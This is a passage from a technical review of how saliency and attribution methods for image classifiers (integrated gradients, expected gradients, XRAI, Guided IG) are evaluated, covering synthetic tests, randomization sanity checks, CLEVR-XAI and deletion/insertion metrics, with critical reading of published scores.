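Researchers who have no correct saliency map to compare against can build the function, the data or the network themselves, so that they know at least part of what a faithful map must show.

### The two-pixel peak

The smallest such test is the two-pixel simulation that led Kapishnikov and colleagues to distrust single pixels. The output peaks at 1, surrounded by random values of at most 0.5. From that peak, setting either pixel to 0 lowers the output by roughly half or more, so a faithful method must give both pixels credit.

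Kapishnikov and colleagues turn this into a rule called Perturbation-ε. If setting pixel i to zero lowers the output by Δy, the pixel's attribution must satisfy

attr(xᵢ) ≥ ε × Δy

for a given ε between 0 and 1. At ε = 1, an attribution that exactly meets the rule equals the loss from removing the pixel, which is sensitivity-n for single pixels. A small ε asks only that a pixel whose removal lowers the output should get some positive attribution.

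Plain gradients fail because the slope at the top of a peak is zero in every direction. Integrated gradients (IG) fails when the random slopes along its path assign all the attribution to one pixel.

A rough calculation suggests this happens often. If the output varies linearly between grid points, instead of along the smoother curve in the XRAI paper, IG with a black baseline gives one of the two pixels an attribution of zero or less in about a quarter of the random landscapes. Averaging over a black and a white baseline lowers this to about a tenth, because the two paths cross different parts of the landscape and their errors partly cancel. Kapishnikov and colleagues use the simulation to argue for grouping, but it also supports averaging.

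Completeness keeps the sum of the pair's attributions between 0.5 and 1, whatever the gradients along the path. The XRAI paper gives the sum as exactly 1, which would require an output of 0 at the baseline. But if the image had a third pixel, the sum for any two would be a fixed total minus the third pixel's attribution, so it would be exactly as unreliable as that attribution.

IG can also break the rule on functions that aren't random. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), it gives x₂ an attribution of 0, although setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The rule is hard to apply to large images. If a network's output falls from 1 to 0 when any one of its n input pixels is missing, attributions that sum to 1 average only 1/n. No complete method can then satisfy the rule with ε above 1/n, which is about 1/50,000 for a 224 × 224 image. The simulation shows that IG can badly misjudge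 a vital pixel, but not how often this happens in a trained network, whose output is probably much less erratic than random numbers on a grid.

### Eighteen scores for expected gradients

Erion and colleagues compared EG with IG, plain gradients and a random ranking on artificial data with 60 numerical features. Each feature varies around zero, the features within certain groups of three have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and the value to predict is a linear function of the features. They trained a model on 900 examples and tested the attributions on 100 more.

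Each of the 18 scores comes from replacing features one after another and measuring the area under the resulting curve. The "keep" tests replace the least important features first and the "remove" tests the most important. The ranking may concern features that raise the output, features that lower it, or features that matter in either direction. The replacement value is the feature's mean, a value resampled from the data, or an estimate from the other features. Higher scores are better throughout. Four of them show the range of the results:

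| Test | Replacement value | EG | IG | Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, raising the output | Mean | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Keep, either direction | Estimate | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| Remove, raising the output | Estimate | 3.525 | 3.365 | −0.020 | −0.106 |
| Remove, either direction | Estimate | 0.880 | 0.822 | 0.616 | 0.275 |

Plain gradients do little better than chance at identifying whether a feature raised or lowered the output. A gradient gives a feature's weight but does not show whether the feature's value in this example is above or below average, and the direction of the effect depends on both.

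EG beat IG on 17 of the 18 scores and lost the other by 0.001. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is the chance of at least 17 wins if the two methods were equally good and the scores were independent. But the scores all come from the same data and largely the same attributions, so a slight advantage in one is likely to appear in most of the others, and the p-value overstates the evidence. The typical gain was about 2 percent and the largest 7 percent. On a second dataset, with 60 independent features, EG won or tied on all 18 scores, again by small margins (4.096 against 4.055 on the first score).

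The tests may also favour EG, because all the replacement values come from the data, as EG's baselines do. In a linear model, EG's attribution of (x − m)w is exactly how much the output falls when the mean m replaces the feature, so the tests with mean replacement score methods on the same quantity that EG computes. IG with a baseline far from the mean could score worse even if its attributions were correct for that baseline.

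The bias should be small in this benchmark because the features average zero, so the usual all-zero baseline is also close to the mean. This may be why the two methods score almost the same. In photographs, black is far from the average pixel, so the same tests could show a larger advantage for EG, but part of that advantage would come only from the match between baselines and replacement values.

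### The patch in the corner

The test on altered MNIST digits is closer to how people use saliency maps. EG's map showed the corner patch, but the edge detector's map did not show it. The patch's brightness is 255 × digit / 9, so each digit has its own shade of grey, about 28 levels from the next.

Averaging over training images suits this case well. About one training image in ten shows the same digit, so its patch is identical and using it as a baseline gives the patch no attribution, but the other nine-tenths can give it some. A single white baseline would always miss the patch on a 9, just as a black one misses it on a 0.

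The example is limited evidence for EG, though. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares EG with an edge detector and gives no scores. An edge detector is not a method for explaining networks, and the comparison does not show how much of EG's success comes from averaging. IG with a black baseline might find the patch just as well on most digits other than 0.

### Maps of networks with random weights

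If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. The model-randomization test replaces the trained weights with random numbers, working down from the output layer, and compares the maps before and after. The data-randomization test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. It can memorise the training images, but it learns no real connection between images and labels, so its accuracy on new images is no better than chance.

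Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in these tests, but guided backpropagation hardly changed, even after every layer had random weights. SWAG averages guided backpropagation within superpixels. If the single-pixel attributions and the colour superpixels both stay the same when the weights change, the SWAG map does too.

For IG, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. In a photograph of a junco, they could still make out the bird's structure after randomizing the weights in several blocks of the network. The ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions also stayed similar. When they kept the signs, the correlation between the rankings fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. They attribute the visual resemblance to IG's multiplication by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline, this factor is the photograph itself,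 and it remains when the gradients turn into noise.

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of this work, found a correlation of nearly 1 for IG on handwritten digits. Two of IG's inventors, Sundararajan and Taly, had already disputed that version in *A Note about* (2018). They attribute the high correlation to dropping the signs and counting the black pixels. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline IG assigns them zero for every network. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation, and two random maps that share zeros at half their pixels already have a correlation above 0.8.

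Without the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. To estimate the correlation expected by chance, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digit images by random numbers in place of gradients. Two such maps of the same digit had an average correlation of 0.424, so the remaining similarity was about what the shared factor xᵢ would produce on its own. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included.

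The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports results with and without signs, so the two sides no longer disagree much about the numbers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports that IG's correlation fell close to zero once the last layer of an Inception network was randomized. The remaining problem is how the maps are displayed. Heatmaps often show absolute values, and rescaling each map to the full range of colours hides that a random network's attributions sum to almost zero. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative attributions separately, and agree that visualization needs more work.

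### Does XRAI pass?

Kapishnikov and colleagues say that IG with black and white baselines passes the visual check. Their evidence is a figure with maps from two networks that classify digits, one trained on correct labels and the other on random ones. The first map marks the strokes of the digit and the second looks random. This is the data-randomization test, although their text describes randomizing the layers of a network. The maps are from IG, before any pixels are grouped into regions.

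Digits are an unusually easy case for this pair of baselines. In a linear model, the averaged attribution is (x − ½)w. Nearly every pixel in an MNIST image is close to black or white, so its distance from mid-grey is about ½. If the weights are random, so are the sizes of the attributions, and the digit disappears from the map. These distances vary more in a photograph, so dark and bright objects could still stand out against a grey background, whatever the weights. The figure therefore does not show that the pair would pass the test on photographs.

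Kapishnikov and colleagues infer that XRAI depends on the model because it uses IG's attributions, which Sundararajan and Taly found to depend on the model. The inference holds for XRAI's ranking of segments. But the segments come only from the image, so their borders stay the same when the model's weights change.

Suppose a random network gives every pixel independent noise. A segment's gain is then an average of noise, and its standard deviation is ten times as large for a segment of 200 pixels as for one of 20,000. Small segments will therefore rank highest and lowest, while large, smooth ones rank in the middle. In a photograph of a finely patterned bird against a clear sky, most of the small segments lie on the bird, so a map of only the top few percent may show neat pieces of bird even though the network has learned nothing about birds. Against dense foliage, the top segments would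 probably be scattered, and the failure would be easier to notice.

An XRAI map can therefore change completely, as measured by rank correlation, and still look like a plausible explanation. A fair test would compare the XRAI map with maps that assign random scores to the same segments, much as Sundararajan and Taly calculated a chance level for IG. Randomizing the model's weights and recomputing the XRAI maps, as researchers have done with chest X-rays, is more informative than inferring XRAI's result from IG's.

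A method can also fail the check without being at fault. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes another altered version of MNIST, in which the brightness of noise scattered across each image encodes the digit. A network trained on these images scored above 99 percent, yet its EG map looked just like that of a random network. The scattered map was correct, because the network relied on scattered pixels. The example is contrived, but according to the article, nobody knows how different the maps of trained and random networks should look for natural images.

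Results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these tasks. A failure on ordinary images is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but it does not prove the method useless.

### Questions about rendered scenes

CLEVR-XAI tests saliency maps without altering the network or the images. For *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) rendered 10,000 scenes of three to ten coloured shapes on a grey surface. A network answers questions about the scenes, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere made of?" The answer depends on one object, so a good map should mark that object and leave the others blank. The network answered 98.2 percent of the 39,761 simple questions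 correctly.

Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the outline of the target. For rank accuracy, if the target covers K pixels, one takes the K pixels with the highest attributions and counts what share of them lie on it. The averages for correctly answered questions were:

| Method | Mass accuracy, target | Rank accuracy, target | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
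| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| IG, average-colour baseline | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradients | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.27 | 0.27 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which performed best, needs no baseline. It passes the score back through the network and divides it at each layer according to fixed rules. Arras and colleagues tried several settings and ten ways of combining the colour channels, and all the numbers are the best results for each method.

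IG's mass accuracy rose from 0.27 to 0.71 when the average colour replaced black as the baseline. This is one of the clearest demonstrations that the baseline matters, but it does not show that an average colour is a more faithful baseline in general. The surface in these scenes and the average colour are both grey, so IG assigns almost no attribution to the surface. That is correct here because the experimenters designed the surface to carry no information. If a network relied on a grey background, IG with the same baseline would wrongly assign almost no attribution to that background.

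The comparison includes neither EG nor XRAI. EG would probably have much of the grey baseline's advantage, since most pixels in the training scenes also show the grey surface. XRAI should get tight outlines easily, because each shape has a single colour. Those outlines could give it a high score for all objects together even if its attributions were poor. Choosing the right object is harder, because the segmentation doesn't use the question. The score on the target would therefore be a good test of whether XRAI's ranking of regions reflects the network.

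Arras and colleagues also use their results to question the randomization tests. Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed those tests but did poorly here, while guided backpropagation failed them and did fairly well. They suspect that a network with random weights is too different from the real one to be very informative about a particular prediction. Guided backpropagation put 58 percent of its attribution on the target and only 14 percent on the other objects combined, so it was not just outlining every shape. Grad-CAM's low score may be partly due to its coarse maps, since its rank accuracy rose to 0.55 on large targets, but its mass accuracy remained low, at 0.29.

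### Planted backgrounds and triggers

One of the tests with planted features includes EG. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network correctly classified 97 percent of pictures of skies and bamboo forests with no animal in them, so it had learned to use the background.

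They compared each map with an ideal one that puts all the attribution on the background and none on the animal. Averaged over 190 images, visual similarity to the ideal map was 0.63 for EG, 0.70 for IG and 0.62 for plain gradients, where 1 means identical. The gap between EG and IG is a little over twice its standard error. This may be because about half of EG's baselines show the same type of background as the image. The background then differs less between the baseline and the image, so more of the attribution may go to the animal. If so, averaging over training images can partly hide a feature that many of them share.

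The ideal map may be slightly wrong, though, because a network that can classify the background alone may still use the animals when they are present. A more lenient comparison weights the background by the method's own attributions for a picture without an animal. EG and IG both scored 0.85 on it, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary under noise, rose from 0.075 to 0.98. Because the scores depend so much on the reference map, the gap between EG and IG under the ideal map is weak evidence against averaging.

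Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for models that classify dog breeds. They saw maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or IG and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. With plain gradients, the median was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With IG, it was 3 for both. A map can contain the right information without helping people find the fault. The study did not include region maps. A highlighted patch of sky might have been easier to notice than scattered pixels.

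Averaging over noise did better in another test with a planted background. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) found that SG-IG-SQ, a smoothed and squared variant of IG, was the most promising method for exposing the false cue. In one example, plain IG marked the object and the sky, while SG-IG-SQ marked the sky. Squaring makes every attribution positive and exaggerates the largest ones, so the improvement may not come from averaging alone.

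In all these tests, the correct answer comes from how the experimenters built the data. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) generates each synthetic image with a "true" heatmap designed to match human intuition. If the network uses a different cue, the benchmark will penalise a method that reveals it. Researchers can be more confident in the answer when they also control what the network learns.

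In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) create a known right answer with a backdoor trigger, a hidden pattern that forces the network to make a chosen prediction. They retrain a network on images that contain the trigger and compute attributions for a test image that also contains it. Then they replace the highest-ranked pixels with those from the clean version of the same image. If the highest-ranked pixels cover the trigger, the forced prediction should disappear quickly. The clean image supplies natural replacement values, so the test needs no black or blurred patches.

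This design could measure separately how much grouping helps and how much it hurts. If the trigger is a visible square in the corner, XRAI's segmentation can follow its edges, provided the square is not too small. Some backdoor attacks instead spread a nearly invisible trigger over the whole image. IG could in principle pick up such a pattern pixel by pixel, but segments that follow the edges in the photograph would average it with everything around it.

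*FunnyBirds* (2023) offers a test at the scale of regions, with 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Experimenters can render the same bird without its beak, measure how the network's output changes, and compare that change with the attribution a map gives to the beak. This kind of comparison would test XRAI's sums directly on regions smaller than the whole image.

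## Tests that remove or restore parts of the image

Researchers usually check a saliency map of an ordinary photograph by changing the pixels it ranks highest. If the map is faithful, changing those pixels should affect the model's output more than changing others does. Most of the published scores for averaged baselines and for XRAI come from these tests.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test overwrites the pixels of a photograph with a replacement value such as black, starting with those of highest attribution. If the ranking is good, the network's score for the original class falls quickly. An insertion test starts with an image filled with the replacement value and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so the score should rise quickly. Researchers usually report the area under the curve of the score against the fraction of pixels changed, which should be small for deletion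 and large for insertion.

Suppose a photograph has four patches that contribute 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to a score of 1, and the contributions add up. Deleting the patches from largest to smallest takes the score from 1 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the area under this curve is 0.30. The opposite order gives an area of 0.70. Inserting the patches from largest to smallest also gives 0.70. When contributions add up like this, the insertion area is always 1 minus the deletion area, so running both tests is redundant. The two tests can disagree in a deep network. For example, if the network needs only one of two traffic lights, inserting one restores the score, but deleting one leaves the score unchanged.

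Both tests use only the order of the attributions, so they cannot check completeness or detect that every attribution is ten times too large. They also run the network on partly erased images, which are usually out of distribution.

### Performance information curves

Kapishnikov and colleagues designed an insertion test of their own to evaluate XRAI, the performance information curve (PIC):

1. Blur the whole photograph.
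2. Restore the highest-ranked pixels to full sharpness, up to a set share of the image area. If these pixels form a region, the result looks like a portrait with an out-of-focus background.
3. Compress this image with WebP in its lossless form, and divide the file size by that of the compressed original. The ratio is the image's information level.
4. Run the classifier on the image.
5. Repeat this for larger areas and many photographs, group the images by information level, and plot the classifier's performance against it.

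The accuracy information curve (AIC) plots the share of images that the network classifies correctly. The softmax information curve (SIC) plots the softmax score for the original class as a fraction of its value for the sharp photograph. A larger area under either curve is better.

Kapishnikov and colleagues plot file size because they think plotting area would penalise maps made of connected regions. One reason is that pixels on edges carry more information than the same number of pixels in a smooth area, so a sketch of a cat is easier to recognise than a small patch of its fur. Another is that people find cluttered pictures harder to take in. This second reason concerns readability, which should not affect a test of faithfulness.

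Using file size puts grainy maps at a disadvantage. Lossless compression predicts pixels from their neighbours, so a blurred image takes up little space. An isolated sharp pixel adds to the file size because it is hard to predict and makes its neighbours harder to predict too. At the same file size, an XRAI image will therefore usually have more sharp pixels than an IG image. PIC would penalise a map that highlighted scattered pixels even if the network really did rely on them.

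The published scores from 2019 are:

| Method | SIC, ResNet50 | AIC, ResNet50 | SIC, Inception | AIC, Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
| IG, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| IG, black | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Plain gradients | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
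| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random pixels | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |
| Gradient times input | 0.315 | 0.392 | 0.298 | 0.409 |

Averaging over a black and a white baseline, instead of using black alone, raised SIC by 0.06 on ResNet50 and 0.07 on Inception. Averaging over four random baselines raised it further on ResNet50, but not clearly on Inception, and took twice as long to compute. All three IG maps are grainy, so the file-size axis probably affects their scores about equally, which makes this comparison fairer than the rest of the table.

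Grouping had a larger effect. XRAI starts from the black and white attributions, and its SIC is 0.17 higher than theirs on ResNet50 and 0.12 higher on Inception. XRAI scores highest on the two curves that Kapishnikov and colleagues plot, SIC on Inception and AIC on ResNet50. Grad-CAM has the higher SIC on ResNet50, however, so their claim that XRAI outperforms all other methods does not hold for every score. The AICs of XRAI and Grad-CAM differ by only 0.001 on one network and 0.003 on the other. The two methods compute their scores in very different ways, but both produce connected regions and score far above every single-pixel method, which suggests that PIC partly measures whether a map consists of regions.

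Kapishnikov and colleagues could have tested this with a simple control, a map that assigns random scores to XRAI's own segments, but they did not include one. Such a map would have the same outlines and a similar file size, so its SIC would show how much of the 0.749 comes from the segments alone. The random map in the table cannot show this because it scores every pixel independently, which makes it as grainy as a map can be.

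Other rows also make small differences hard to interpret. On ResNet50, an edge detector, which ignores the network, had a better AIC than IG with a black baseline, and multiplying gradients by pixel values did worse than random pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues support PIC by noting that its rankings agree with how the maps look and how well they cover the objects. This agreement is weak evidence that PIC measures faithfulness, because unfaithful maps can also look right.

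### Deletion tests of different baselines

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee ran deletion tests on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 classified correctly. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the mean or blurred copies and tracked the logit of the correct class. Averaging over baselines drawn from training images or uniform noise did better than most other choices. A single blurred baseline did as well when the test also used blurring to remove pixels.

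They also tried removing a whole region, since neighbouring pixels reveal much of what a single missing pixel contained. They found the centre of mass of each saliency map and replaced a box around that point in the image. All the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. Objects in photographs are usually near the middle, and so is the centre of mass of random noise, so this test could hardly separate good maps from bad ones. It would also fail on a picture of two birds, where the centre of mass may fall between them.

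Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee doubt that the comparison was entirely fair, because they used 500 samples for every method even though EG converges more slowly than IG. They also wonder whether the uniform noise baseline would have done better if the test had replaced pixels with uniform noise.

Results on tabular data were different. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021), Haug, Zürn and colleagues tested IG and three other attribution methods on five datasets, including spam emails, card fraud and motion-sensor readings. They overwrote the top-ranked features with random noise and measured the fall in the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall. No baseline was best in every test. Samples from the training data and Gaussian noise around the input generally did well, but uniform noise often barely beat a random control. Haug and colleagues suggest this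 is because uniform noise produces values unlike the real data.

A constant baseline did about as well as training samples in their tests. This may be because they rescaled the continuous features to have a mean of zero, so an all-zero baseline is also an average one, as in the artificial data Erion and colleagues used.

### Does EG overrate the background?

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* that EG often gives too much importance to irrelevant background. Their alternative, Local Path Integration (LPI), is EG with baselines drawn only from training images in the same cluster as the new image. It sorts the training images into seven or nine clusters according to the network's logits.

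They compared the methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using 20 gradient computations each for IG, EG and LPI, and the mean colour as the replacement value:

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPI | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |
| EG | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| IG | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Plain gradients | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
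| Random | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.356 |

EG beat IG in every column, so the paper's results support averaging even though it criticises EG. LPI beat EG clearly on insertion but only slightly on deletion. Plain gradients had by far the best deletion score on ResNet-34, although Yang and colleagues describe LPI as consistently better than the other methods. IG's deletion score on that network was worse than random, which could be due to either the method or the test.

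The only evidence that EG overrates the background is a set of example maps. They show attribution around the objects, but nobody knows how much the network used those surroundings. Sampling error may be the cause. The baselines are random training photographs, so they differ greatly from the image even in the background, and 20 samples may be too few for the resulting noise to cancel. EG did improve with more samples. LPI did better with five samples than EG did with 20.

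LPI also compares the photograph with different baselines, which are images for which the network gives outputs similar to the photograph's. Its attributions therefore explain what sets the photograph apart from those images. For a goldfinch, the baselines might mostly be other animals, and features that the network finds in all of them would receive little attribution. A map with less background may be correct for this narrower comparison, and does not prove that EG's map was wrong.

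### Weighted and equal averages

Tran and colleagues tested Weighted IG on seven networks, six convolutional and one vision transformer. They used two scores: the area under a deletion curve, and overlap, the share of the highest-ranked pixels that lie inside an outline that people drew around the object. They average the overlap over different numbers of pixels. What they call EG is an equal average over Weighted IG's six baselines, and does not include training images. They also added both kinds of averaging to SmoothGrad and to IDGI, a variant of IG that scales the gradients at each step of the path by how much the output changed there. The means over the seven networks were:

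| Method | Score | Original method | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Deletion (lower is better) | – | 0.0575 | 0.0428 |
| IG | Overlap (higher is better) | – | 0.4071 | 0.4554 |
| SmoothGrad | Deletion | 0.0799 | 0.0241 | 0.0183 |
| SmoothGrad | Overlap | 0.4820 | 0.4850 | 0.5190 |
| IDGI | Deletion | 0.0695 | 0.0526 | 0.0501 |
| IDGI | Overlap | 0.5323 | 0.6121 | 0.6198 |

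Weighted IG beat equal weights on both deletion and overlap for every network. The deletion score improved by 19 percent on the vision transformer to 36 percent on ResNet101, and the overlap score by 6 to 19 percent. These are average improvements, and many single images may not show them, because the scores varied a lot between images. On DenseNet121, the standard deviation of the deletion score with equal weights was 0.095, larger than the mean of 0.084. The overlap scores are better evidence than the deletion scores, because Weighted IG sets its weights with a small deletion test. However, a map can score well on overlap by marking the object even if the network didn't use it.

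For IDGI, most of the benefit came from using several baselines rather than from weighting them unequally. Averaging equally over six baselines instead of one lowered its deletion score by 24 percent and raised its overlap by 15 percent. Unequal weights improved these scores by only about 5 percent and 1 percent more. The table has no result for IG with one baseline, so it does not show whether averaging itself helps IG.

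The SmoothGrad result is less clear. Equal weighting cut the deletion score by 70 percent but barely changed the average overlap, and overlap fell on four of the seven networks. The same change can therefore affect the two measures very differently. Tran and colleagues describe SmoothGrad as averaging gradients, whereas their multi-baseline versions average IG maps, so the lower deletion score may come partly from replacing gradients with IG.

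Tran and colleagues repeated the comparison on two networks that locate objects in photographs, using only 80 images. Unequal weights again improved both scores, although overlap rose by only 2 percent on one network.

### Changing the path

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Guided Integrated Gradients* that much of the noise in IG maps comes from the straight integration path, and that most remedies reduce the noise without addressing its cause. Grouping reduces the effect of outliers after IG has produced them, and averaging over several straight paths dilutes them.

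They found that the gradient along that path was about ten times as large as the rate at which the output changed. Most of the gradient therefore has little to do with the path's overall effect on the output. Gradients at different points on the path tend to be similar, so the irrelevant parts accumulate as noise instead of cancelling, as they would if they pointed in random directions.

Guided IG chooses its path as it goes:

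1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient at every pixel.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, select the 10 percent with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only these pixels towards their values in the photograph, and add each pixel's gradient times its change to its attribution.
4. Recompute the gradients and repeat until the whole photograph has appeared.

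Guided IG changes pixels with steep gradients last, by which time their gradients may have shrunk. Completeness still holds, as it does for any path from the baseline to the image. To keep the path from passing through strange images, Guided IG can return it to the straight line at fixed points called anchors. Each step depends on the previous one, so the steps for a single image cannot run in parallel.

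The rule can also remove real attribution. Suppose the output is x₁x₂, the image is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0.1). At the baseline, the gradient is 0.1 for the first pixel and zero for the second, so the second pixel moves first. Its gradient stays at zero until it reaches 1, so it receives no attribution. The first pixel then moves and receives the whole attribution of 1. Ordinary IG would assign 0.55 to the first pixel and 0.45 to the second, which fits better because the output is zero if either pixel is zero. Anchors reduce this problem by bringing the path closer to a straight line.

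Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues used the SIC test to compare IG and Guided IG, alone and inside XRAI. Except for Grad-CAM, the methods used black and white baselines, and Guided IG had 40 anchors. The last column is for Open Images, another collection of photographs:

| Method | MobileNet | Inception | ResNet | ResNet, Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.402 | 0.499 | 0.544 | 0.694 |
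| Guided IG | 0.453 | 0.551 | 0.592 | 0.734 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.691 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.662 |
| XRAI with IG | 0.671 | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.843 |
| XRAI with Guided IG | 0.692 | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.866 |

Changing the path raised IG's score by 0.04 to 0.05, but by only about 0.02 once XRAI had grouped the pixels. This suggests that changing the path and grouping pixels remove some of the same noise, which is mild evidence that grouping does more than improve the look of the maps. Comparing paths within XRAI is also fairer than comparing regions with single pixels, because both maps consist of regions.

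Grouping again had a much larger effect than the choice of path, adding between 0.15 and 0.27 to IG's score. But Grad-CAM beat ordinary XRAI on all three ImageNet networks, repeating its win in the 2019 table. XRAI had a large lead over Grad-CAM on Open Images.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't remove pixels. They computed attributions along a loop from a photograph through two random points and back. They define the correct attribution as the average over all possible paths. Every loop has a reverse that cancels it, so this average is zero for each pixel. Over 10,000 loops, the mean squared error of Guided IG was roughly a fifth to a quarter of IG's on MobileNet and Inception, and a little over a quarter on ResNet. This supports their account of the noise. However, the test also favours any method that gives small attributions, and Guided IG follows paths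 with small gradients.

### How the replacement value affects the ranking

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues examined how much such scores depend on what replaces the removed pixels. They ran deletion tests of more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 photographs. Their 11 replacement values included zero, the mean, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement value, both on ResNet50 and on a vision transformer.

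This happens even in a linear model, where IG gets the best possible deletion score if its baseline matches the replacement value, just as mean replacement suits EG. Suppose one pixel has value 0.5 and weight 2, and another has value 0.9 and weight 1. Replacing them with black lowers the output by 1.0 and 0.9 respectively, so a good map should rank the first pixel higher. Replacing them with mid-grey (0.5) lowers it by 0 and 0.4, so the second pixel should rank higher.

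Picard and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, IG with a zero baseline is among the best methods when the test replaces pixels with zero. They also claim that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best when the test adds uniform noise to the pixels. However, their noise runs from 0 to 1, so it can only brighten a pixel, and brightening the pixels with the largest weights first raises the output. The best deletion order is therefore the reverse of the one they give. Their main conclusion still holds, because the best order under this noise depends only on the weights, whereas with zero replacement it also depends on the pixel values.

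Insertion tests gave much more stable rankings than deletion tests, but Picard and colleagues think this stability is misleading. They measured how unusual each image was for the network by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the nearest training image. On average, 80 percent of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution inputs. An insertion test starts with an unnatural image, so it favours methods that bring the network back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps. Most of the deletion score came from more natural images, so deletion tests avoid much of this problem.

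The results depend on the replacement values, which weakens the evidence for averaging. In one of their tests, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee replaced pixels with the mean, which favours baseline distributions centred near the mean. The blurred baseline did especially well when the replacement was also blurred. Yang and colleagues also used the mean colour, which probably helped EG against IG with a black baseline. If the noise Haug and colleagues used was centred on zero, it would similarly have favoured baselines that average zero.

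Weighted IG has a different problem. The equal and unequal averages use the same baselines, so the replacement value doesn't obviously favor either. But Weighted IG chooses its weights by covering pixels with a neutral value, and another value could lead to different weights and a different deletion score. The IDGI comparison is better evidence for averaging than most of these results because both deletion and overlap scores improved, and measuring overlap doesn't involve replacing pixels. Overlap measures agreement with human outlines, though, so it cannot confirm that the maps became more faithful.

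PIC is an insertion test, so the finding about out-of-distribution inputs is a serious problem for XRAI's scores. The 80 percent figure may not apply exactly, because PIC plots file size and uses blurring. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose blurring because the results look like real photographs with a blurred background. They do when the map restores a whole bird, as XRAI and Grad-CAM can, but an IG map restores scattered specks, and a blurred photograph with sharp specks looks like nothing in the training data. The network may therefore do better on XRAI's images because they look more natural, even if XRAI's map is no more faithful than IG's.

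Blurring also leaves information in the image, such as the yellow of a goldfinch. For this reason, Picard and colleagues argue that a replacement should not depend on the photograph. Software that fills in missing areas realistically has the same problem. If a network recognises huskies by snow, the software may replace deleted snow with more snow, and may even fill the dog's place with snow.

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score does not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues proposed this difference as DiffID, hoping that the effects of unnatural images would largely cancel. Their printed definition, in which the deletion test removes the least important pixels, is probably a slip, because it would make the two images identical and the score always zero. Picard and colleagues tested the same kind of difference, called SRG, with ten replacement values and found that its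 rankings were also unstable.

To address this, they generate a replacement image for each network by adjusting an image until the activations entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that it carries little information for that network. This removed information with less distortion than the existing replacements, but did not eliminate the trade-off between removing information and avoiding distortion. The procedure may also fail to find the best image.

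### Retraining the network

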